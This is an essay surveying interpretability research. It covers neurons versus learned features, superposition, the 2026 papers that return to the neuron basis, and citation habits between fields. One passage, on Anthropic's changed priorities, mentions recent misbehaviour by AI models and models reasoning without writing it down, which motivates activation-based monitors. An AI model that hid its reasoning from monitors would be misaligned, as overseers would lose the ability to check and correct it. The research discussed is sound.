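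Four years later, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They used more than 60,000 images in which people had outlined about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded only 0.5% of the time, marked the image regions above that level, and compared these regions with the outlines. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area the two covered. This is a lenient standard. Two 100-pixel regions that share only 10 pixels would pass, because their overlap is 10/190, or 5.3%.

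Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes. The rotated layer contained the same information, but the number of concepts detected by at least one unit fell by about 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

The two results can both be right, because they depend on different parts of the activation range. Szegedy and colleagues judged a handful of extreme images by eye, while Bau and colleagues scored a wider range against labels. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and another to cars, each with values up to 10, and no image contains both. A direction that weights the neurons by 0.8 and 0.6 gives values up to 8 for dogs and 6 for cars. Every image above 6 contains a dog, so anyone who looks at only the top few will call it a dog direction. With a cut-off of 4, the set includes every dog that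 scored above 5 on the dog neuron and every car that scored above 6.7 on the car neuron, so the direction no longer looks specific to dogs.

Bau's experiment is better, but it compares neurons only with random directions, which are a weak baseline. In 2018 Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi found that learned combinations of units usually matched a concept better than the best single unit. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025), Nolan Dey and colleagues compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and reported that the components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. So neurons can be much better than random axes and still be worse than other axes a researcher could choose. The recordings from face cells in monkeys had shown the same pattern.

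### Do readable neurons matter?

A neuron might have a clear meaning but contribute little to the network's output. Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in 2018 in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activity for its favourite class of image and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. The researchers then switched neurons off and measured the loss in accuracy. Highly selective neurons turned out to be no more important than unselective ones. Networks that had memorised random labels were also more easily damaged by the loss of individual directions than networks that had learned something general.

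Bolei Zhou, Bau and colleagues replied the same year that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, a unit that matters only for one dog breed can change overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network stops recognizing that breed entirely. When they measured each class separately, removing a selective unit often greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes. The reply is convincing about overall accuracy, but a clear meaning still does not guarantee that a unit has an effect, so a researcher has to test for both.

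Language researchers had meanwhile also found single neurons that tracked recognizable features. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether the review was positive. A threshold on this unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, against 92.9% for a classifier that used all the units. Two years later, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found two neurons, out of 1,300 in a recurrent language model, that tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. Switching one of them off made the model much worse at choosing the right verb form.

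Fahim Dalvi, Nadir Durrani and colleagues searched more systematically by ranking neurons according to how much they helped a probe predict linguistic properties. Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov later pointed out that such a ranking can reflect the probe as much as the neurons, and can pick out information the model does not use.

Researchers then became more doubtful about single neurons. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a BERT neuron usually shared an obvious pattern within one data set, but that the pattern changed from one data set to the next. They found the same for random directions. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons in large language models seemed rarely to correspond to clean features. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time.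 They concluded that early layers represent many features in superposition, while middle layers have some neurons that seem dedicated to one feature. That year, Bricken's team gave the median neuron in a one-layer model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14.

### Where a transformer has preferred axes

Whether neurons are worth interpreting also depends on which numbers a researcher calls neurons. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP block, which processes the vector for each word separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the MLP block turns the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream into 14,336 neuron values, using a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. It then computes 4,096 weighted sums of these values and adds them to the residual stream.

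Like the ReLU in the two-neuron example, this function privileges the neuron axes. Whittington and colleagues' energy cost is another reason for factors to align with neurons. No comparable function acts on the residual stream, so Anthropic researchers using this argument in 2021 expected its axes to be no more special than any other directions.

In 2023 Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah found that individual dimensions were special anyway, because a few had much larger values than the rest. NLP researchers had already noticed this in BERT and similar models. The Anthropic team ruled out several explanations, including the normalisation steps and the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which left Adam, the algorithm most developers use to train transformers, as the remaining explanation.

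Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, according to how large its gradients have been. On the first step, this moves all parameters with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. Suppose the gradient for two parameters is (5, 0). Adam changes only the first. If the axes are rotated by 53 degrees, as in network B, the same gradient becomes (3, 4), and Adam changes both parameters equally, so the step goes in a different direction. Plain gradient descent would go in the same direction in both cases. In a 2024 follow-up, Caples and Neuhaus trained small language models with and without Adam, and the outlier dimensions largely disappeared without it.

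A dimension can have large values without meaning anything, so this finding is not a reason to read the residual stream one axis at a time. But it does show that the training algorithm can also favour some axes, so we cannot tell which axes are special from a model's equations alone.

### Circuits made of neurons

The return to neurons began with a correction to earlier work on circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) noted that this work had compared SAE features with the outputs of MLP blocks, which are weighted sums of neurons and have no privileged axes. The group, mostly at the research organisation Transluce, used the neuron values themselves instead. (The first author is Aryaman Arora, not the Arora of the word-sense paper.)

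Their main test was a benchmark that Samuel Marks and colleagues had built for SAE circuits. Llama 3.1 8B sees the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and has to prefer "are" to "is". The score m is the gap between the model's values for the right and the wrong verb. To test a circuit C, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

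where m(M) is the score of the whole model and m(∅) is the score with every neuron at its average. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit scores 3.6 and the averaged model scores 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, removing only the circuit, which should leave the model unable to tell the verbs apart.

Using neuron values instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap with SAEs. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons then gave nearly perfect results.

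The neurons in a small circuit can still be uninterpretable, so the group also looked at what they do. To answer a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The group found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six categories, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Turning the neurons in a category up or down changed the answer as expected for five of the six. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

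This is good evidence that some neurons carry out recognisable steps. But people picked the 23 neurons by hand from 257, and the main benchmark has only four simple sentence patterns. Arora, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### "Already clean"

The boldest claim came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had worked with Olah on the 2020 essays about image classifiers. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its most important evidence for superposition, a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had found the circuit in 2019 and assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature. Cammarata now reports that none do,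 and knows of no other published circuit whose structure would suggest superposition.

When first studied, InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car. This differs from the result in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but the features in that paper's main experiments were independent of one another, so the network had no related features to merge.

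The evidence for language models is less complete. A neuron in a modern language model multiplies two numbers, one of which can be positive or negative, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

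Some of the improvement probably comes from better tools and newer models, but some comes from the counting method. A neuron with one job when it is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative counts as two clean poles. "One job" can also include offshoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, an idea revived from a 2021 paper. It is easy to invent a connection after the fact, so the best evidence for recursive generalization is that researchers can watch a neuron acquire its offshoots during training.

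### Removing the weakest activations

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a more technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's average loss at predicting the next token rose by only 2.9%.

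Whether a 2.9% increase in loss is small depends on the comparison. Under the scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, loss falls with the 0.05th power of training compute, so we would expect that increase from a model trained with a little over half the compute. The exponent comes from much older models, so it is only a rough guide. By a similar measure, OpenAI's autoencoder with 16 million features did far worse. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction left the model about as good as one trained with 10% of the compute.

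Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and other models used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but this test is easy for a neuron that responds to, say, Colorado, because few random passages are about anything similar. In two harder tests, simulating a neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it, and the agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

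These results mostly concern strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range. Szegedy and colleagues had also looked only at the extreme end, which made their random directions look meaningful. Tigges and colleagues have a better reason to focus on strong activations, because they showed that the model depends mainly on them.

### What a neuron adds

Most complaints about polysemantic neurons concerned their input side, or what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, concentrated on the output side, or what neurons do when they fire.

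Whenever an MLP neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is clearly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, even though its output does one thing. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

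They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were more spread out across neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

The 1% figure is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but it suggests that those inputs often call for the same output. Whether neurons are the right units therefore depends on what a researcher wants to know. Someone who needs a detector that fires only on password cracking will still have trouble with the John neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap, tested neurons as practical tools. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on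 labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

### One neuron or several?

Even if most neurons are readable, a model may use them in groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded which neurons were most influential on each of ten million prompts, linked the neurons that often appeared together, and looked for tightly linked groups.

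One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Those layers have 86,016 neurons. When the researchers switched off all but these six and another four, which are nearly always active, the predictions hardly changed. They then kept only some of the six and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predictions moved from the original ones.

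| Neurons kept out of the six | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only the ones in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

Either the neuron in layer 14 alone or the other five together can perform most of the group's function. An experimenter who removed one neuron at a time, as Morcos and colleagues did, would therefore have concluded that none of the six mattered. But in a group without such backups, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

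The method also gives a rough idea of how much remains unexplained. For 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Most of the groups handled common phrases, suppressed particular words or did other simple jobs. Only 3.7% of them did retrieval or computation. The remaining 89.7% of prompts may depend on groups that the search missed, since it looked only at the last token of each prompt and assigned each neuron to one group at a time. They may also depend on computations that no small group of neurons performs.

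Neurons and learned features may overlap more than this debate suggests. A transcoder is a wider, sparser network trained to imitate an MLP block. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", meaning that they line up with neurons in the MLP. When researchers retrain a transcoder with a different random seed, the features that change are mostly those that don't line up with neurons. The neuron-aligned features are therefore more reliable, though learned features as a whole still score higher than neurons on standard interpretability tests.

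### Which history the papers credit

The new papers credit different sources. Arora, Wu and colleagues cite Smolensky for the idea that concepts need not line up with neurons, and Anthropic's 2021 work for the privileged basis. They also note that Bricken's and Gurnee's groups had already studied the right neuron values in 2023. Cammarata mostly re-examines work from the same circle of researchers, including the 2020 essay, the 2021 paper on multimodal neurons and OpenAI's automated descriptions.

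Tigges and colleagues go back further, crediting Bau's network dissection, Radford's sentiment neuron and the word-sense work of Sanjeev Arora's group. They also cite a 1985 psychology paper by Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin for the point that seemingly unrelated examples can belong together once one understands what connects them. Shone and Dunlap cite the groups of Olah, Bricken and Gurnee for the objection that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, and Bolukbasi's group for the finding that a neuron's apparent meaning depends on the data set.

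The earliest language-model neuron study that Shilov and colleagues cite is a 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues on the text patterns that neurons detect and the words they promote. They omit Lakretz's earlier work on two neurons for singular and plural subjects, even though grammatical agreement is one of their main examples. The omission is understandable because Lakretz studied an older kind of network, but that work was an early case of a few neurons controlling the same behaviour.

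### Objections to the 2026 results

The sparsity figure in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* came from a single model. The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on 28 November. For each model, the group worked out how many neurons it had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number rose sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite.

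A large number of active neurons doesn't make any one of them harder to understand, so this doesn't weaken the claim about single jobs. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to follow a whole prediction neuron by neuron. The group also noticed that Tigges and colleagues had left alone an expert that processes every token. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, though a better way of choosing them would bring that down to 12%.

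Another objection is that in two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, nor had it run its planned test of Cammarata's 90% figure.

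Cammarata admits that the share of neurons with one job depends on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata considered leaving the number out, but early readers wanted one. He estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, based only on strong activations in small samples.

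The choice of text matters too, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had found with BERT. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous post by testingthewaters (2026), praises Goodfire's work but argues that interpretability is most valuable in situations nobody has seen before. It suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns the model must learn on the spot. A description that works on ordinary web pages might fail on the inputs that worry safety researchers. The writer expects at least some of the results to hold for the leading companies' unpublished architectures, but regrets that nobody outside those companies can check.

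### Anthropic changes course

While some researchers were going back to neurons, others were giving up on full decomposition. Anthropic (2025) still described a two-step approach of finding the features a model uses and then working out how they interact. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety.

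Anthropic's team followed a year later. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on trying to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

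Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehaviour by Claude and other models, which someone has to investigate, and the worry that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better at doing this than its predecessors. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Such a monitor can be useful without a complete list of the model's parts, but its designers still have to choose which neurons or directions it reads.

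## What do citation patterns show, and what can they not show?

No published study appears to have measured how often papers on mechanistic interpretability and representation learning cite each other, so each complaint about missing references, such as Casper's, is based on only a few papers. The closest available measurements cover other pairs of fields or the citation habits of NLP as a whole.

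### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the split between AI safety, which they associate with catastrophic risks and technical guarantees, and AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and the rest matched both.

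They then linked authors who had written a paper together and measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Of all the collaborations, 83.1% joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) are both lower because a collaboration between the groups counts once in the total but lowers the share for each group. For every 100 collaborations between the groups, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 277 out of 377 for safety, 214 out of 314 for ethics, and 491 out of 591 overall.

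The 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so when two people write a safety paper together, that paper pushes both towards the safety group. An author whose papers match only safety keywords can never have written with one whose papers match only ethics keywords, because a joint paper's keywords would count for both of them. One of the study's significance tests shuffles the labels at random, which doesn't correct for this bias. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists.

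Other results from the study suggest a milder separation. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence comes from the network's overall structure rather than the division between safety and ethics.

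Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because they considered citations a noisy sign of influence. They accept that their results measure social distance and may miss an exchange of ideas. Co-authorship can link work that direct citations do not. Yun's paper on BERT, for example, is linked to classical sparse coding through its co-author Bruno Olshausen but does not directly cite his early work.

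### How far back NLP papers look

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted citations within natural language processing (NLP). It covered every paper from two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, more than 185,000 in total. Interpretability research was central in the resulting citation graph, and researchers in other parts of NLP cited it often. The older interpretability community was therefore well known in its own field, which makes it harder to explain why newcomers missed it. The study does not measure how often mechanistic interpretability researchers cited that community's work.

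*Forgotten Knowledge* (Janvijay Singh and colleagues, 2023) measured the age of the works cited in about 71,500 NLP papers. Around 62% were from the five years before the citing paper, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. At that rate, about 17% of a 2023 paper's citations would have to cover everything before 2013, including nearly all of classical sparse coding and all of connectionism.

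A growing field would produce similar numbers even if its authors had no preference for recent work. Suppose the number of papers published each year doubles every four years, and authors choose what to cite at random from everything published so far. Then 58% of their references would be to papers from the last five years, and 18% would be to papers more than ten years old. Changes in the age of cited papers over time are better evidence of a preference for recent work than their age at any one time. Singh and colleagues found that the median age of cited papers rose from 1990 to 2014 and then fell. Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues later compared 20 fields using about 240 million papers. They also found that the age of cited papers had fallen in NLP and machine learning, and concluded that growth in publishing was not directly responsible.

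According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Saphra went through the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference held around the time mechanistic interpretability got its name. More than three times as many papers cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as cited any one of the main NLP conferences. Each paper counts once, however many times it cites CVPR. Part of the difference must be due to CVPR being much larger than any of the NLP conferences. The count fits the view that machine learning researchers at the time treated vision as central and language as an application, but it doesn't show what the small group around Olah was reading.

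### Opening the reference lists

The table below shows whether five landmark texts on mechanistic interpretability cite six earlier works on distributed codes, sparse coding and disentanglement. The first text is *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay in which Olah and colleagues proposed superposition. A blank cell means the citation was not checked, not that it is missing.

| Text | Hinton and colleagues, 1986 | Thorpe, 1989 | Smolensky, 1990 | Olshausen and Field, 1996–97 | Bengio and colleagues, 2012 | Sanjeev Arora's group, 2016 |
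|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In*, 2020 | | | | | Not where it mentions disentanglement | |
| *Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022 | Not in the original | Yes | Not in the original | | | Only after revision |
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | | | | Yes | | |
| Tigges and colleagues, 2026 | | | | | | Yes |

The entry for *Zoom In* relies on Casper's reading of the essay. Nine cells out of thirty are too few to estimate how often these texts cite older work. Only the last column has enough entries to suggest a change over time. After readers prompted the revision of the 2022 paper, another paper from the same company cited the word-sense research in 2023, and Tigges and colleagues, at a different company, cited it in 2026. The readers' correction may have spread from one paper to the next, but the later authors could also have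 found the work on their own.

*Towards Monosemanticity* illustrates two problems with counting citations. Bricken and colleagues name sparse coding, compressed sensing, distributed representations and several other related fields, then refer readers to the related-work section of *Toy Models of Superposition*. A count of their references would therefore include one 2022 paper in place of many older ones. They also discuss Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder as an attempt at disentanglement, while OpenAI's researchers used the same 2013 paper as a source for their sparse autoencoders. Anyone measuring citations between fields has to decide which field such a paper belongs to, and that decision can change the result.

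Citation practice varies even among the 2026 papers on neurons. Shone and Dunlap cite twelve works for the three observations that turned researchers away from neurons, and the oldest is from 2020. Tigges and colleagues, who published in the same month, cite work from as far back as 1985.

Some recent papers connect the fields more directly:

- *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and mathematical work on when dictionary learning can recover a unique answer, alongside recent work on the instability of sparse autoencoders.
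- *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by David Klindt and colleagues on disentangling natural data with sparse coding over time. It also cites Klindt's 2025 work on superposition, so one researcher's move between fields accounts for both references.
- *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) cites Locatello's study of disentanglement and a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability.
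- *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) applies mechanistic methods to the models that disentanglement researchers used, and cites both literatures.

These papers show that the fields do not completely ignore each other. But they are a poor guide to how common citations between the fields are, because their subjects almost require such citations.

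In the other direction, *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* cites *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review. Two other disentanglement papers, *Mechanistic Independence* and *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024), cite Bengio's review and Comon's 1994 paper on ICA, but whether they also cite mechanistic interpretability work has not been checked. Their titles are not evidence that they do, because in these papers "mechanism" refers to the way factors influence the data or one another, not to a part of a trained network.

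The same ambiguity makes automated searches unreliable. In April 2025, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a research database, for their paper *Unboxing the Black Box* and found only 24 papers. Web of Science doesn't index the blogs and forums where much of the research had appeared, and some relevant papers never use the phrase. In PubMed, a medical database, most of the results were about biological mechanisms. One combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of a brain tumour.

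Roytburg and Miller's sample would have a similar gap because it excludes preprints and company reports. Of the five texts in the table, only the one by Cunningham and colleagues later appeared at one of the 12 conferences in the sample. Without web publications, a large citation study of this field would leave out most of the works people argue about.

### Where the reviews begin

Newcomers often learn a field's history from its guides and reviews. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start the history of language model research in 2021 or 2022. A reader of such a guide would not learn about Radford's 2017 sentiment neuron or Lakretz's 2019 work on grammatical number.

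Some reviews have an explicit starting date. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, accepted work from 2018 onwards, with an emphasis on 2025 and 2026. They also allowed older work that introduced a core concept or method, but excluded what they called outdated works that were not relevant to the field's foundations or recent methods. This is a reasonable way to keep a review of a fast-moving subject manageable, but older work can qualify for the exception only if someone knows about it and recognises it as foundational.

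Without that exception, the date rule would exclude Olshausen and Field's papers, the β-VAE, and the sparse word vectors of 2015 and 2017. The word-sense work by Sanjeev Arora's group appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal in 2018, so it falls on both sides of the cutoff. Locatello's 2018 study of 12,600 models meets the date rule but doesn't fit the list of methods, which includes circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors. The review's history presents mechanistic interpretability as a response to the limits of saliency maps (which highlight influential parts of an input), probes and attention visualizations. A reader would conclude that the field descended mainly from other ways of explaining a model's decisions.

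Barez and colleagues, whose review came out four months later, trace the field much further back. They start with Minsky and Papert's 1969 analysis of what simple networks can and cannot compute, then turn to the 1986 work on distributed representations. They describe how Jeffrey Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the internal states of a recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. They also compare today's circuits with the finite state automata (simple step-by-step machines) that researchers extracted from recurrent networks in the 1990s. They cite Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and three later works on sparse coding, and say that sparse autoencoders build directly on them.

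Authorship may help explain the difference. Barez's co-authors include Naomi Saphra, who had written about the forgotten NLP research, and Hassan Sajjad, who had helped search for linguistic neurons in 2019. Yoshua Bengio is a senior adviser. Even so, their account of the field's roots omits disentanglement, which Bengio had set out as an aim in 2012, though a later chapter compares sparse autoencoders with ICA. The two reviews appeared in the same year and cover much of the same recent research, so a student's idea of the earlier work depends a good deal on which one they read.

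### Activation patching loses two years

A guide can also misdate the origin of an idea. Activation patching is a standard way to test whether some part of a network affects its output. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and sees how the output changes.

Jesse Vig and colleagues used this method in 2020 to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "she" a higher probability than "he". They kept this text but set one neuron to the value it would have had if the sentence had been about a man, then measured the proportional change in the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she". If the ratio rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect would be 0.3/0.2 − 1, or 0.5. Atticus Geiger and colleagues used a similar method the same year to test whether a network followed a particular line of reasoning about language.

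In a popular 2022 guide, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda attributed activation patching to a paper published that year by Kevin Meng and colleagues. The paper, known as ROME, used patching to find where a language model stores facts and then edited those facts. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the technique was already two years old. They also note that Nanda classified patching as mechanistic interpretability but ROME, which relies on it, as something else.

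Meng and colleagues had cited Vig's paper for the method, so they were not to blame. The credit was lost later, when the guide pointed readers to the paper that had used the method most prominently. A citation graph would have shown that ROME cited Vig, but a reader of the guide had no reason to check.

The technique's many names make its history harder to follow. Vig's group called it causal mediation analysis, a term from statistics for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Geiger's group called it interchange intervention, and Meng's called it causal tracing. A search for "activation patching" would probably miss the earliest papers. The correct date was still available, since Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list both 2020 papers among the field's milestones.

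### Reading without citing, and citing without reading

Authors can know a work well without citing it. Bruno Olshausen co-wrote the BERT paper, which does not cite his own papers from the 1990s. Bricken and colleagues thank Olshausen, a founder of sparse coding, for detailed comments on *Towards Monosemanticity*, so they had discussed that work with him regardless of what their reference list contains.

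Ideas can also become too familiar to cite, which the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation. Most papers that use PCA do not cite Karl Pearson, who described it in 1901, though Barez and colleagues do. Sparse coding may be becoming this familiar in interpretability research, where "dictionary learning" is now an everyday term. Failing to cite Olshausen and Field in 2026 would therefore be weaker evidence of ignorance than failing to cite them in 2020.

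A missing citation is much better evidence of what readers could find than of what the authors had read. Whether the authors knew about the earlier work makes little difference to readers.

The presence of a citation is weak evidence that the cited work influenced the citing one. In a study published in 2022, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 of their references. The authors said that 54% of these references had little or no influence on them. References to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to have had a substantial influence, so citing a classic may be stronger evidence of influence than the average citation.

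Some authors may not have read what they cite. In 2003, Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury studied misprints in about 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper. They found 196 misprinted citations but only 45 different misprints, which suggests that most of the errors were copied from other reference lists. From the ratio of 45 to 196, they estimated that a little over a fifth of the citing authors had read the original. This estimate is probably too low, since people can read a paper and still copy its reference from elsewhere.

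In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach and colleagues tried to separate citation from influence by reading and labelling 556 papers by hand. They found that many new NLP methods depend heavily on findings from interpretability research, but that highly influential papers outside the subfield cited its findings without being driven by them. Counting references would not have distinguished these two kinds of citation.

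Reading the sentence around a citation helps in judging whether the earlier work was used. In their 2026 paper on circuits made of neurons, Arora and colleagues cite a 1986 work by Smolensky in the first sentence of the abstract. They credit him with a general idea, which they then qualify, but none of their experiments builds on his work.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the paper version of Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet, has a more revealing footnote about sparse coding. It notes that the original research treated biological neurons as the sparse factors that explained natural images, whereas interpretability researchers treat a network's neurons as the data and look for the sparse factors behind them. The footnote shows that its writers understood what the older method was for and how they had changed it, but not where they learned this.

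## Which earlier results had to be found again?

Reference lists can show that a citation is missing, but not whether the missing work would have helped. It would have helped only if it contained a specific result whose conditions also held for the newer problem. Five findings in interpretability research seem to have clear precedents, but only the first two were largely rediscoveries of results already known in another field.

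### Different seeds, different features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In 2024, the seed did not seem to matter much. Dan Braun and colleagues compared two seeds in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) and described their training as robust to the choice of seed. In early tests on GPT-2, more than 90% of features reappeared when training was repeated with a second seed.

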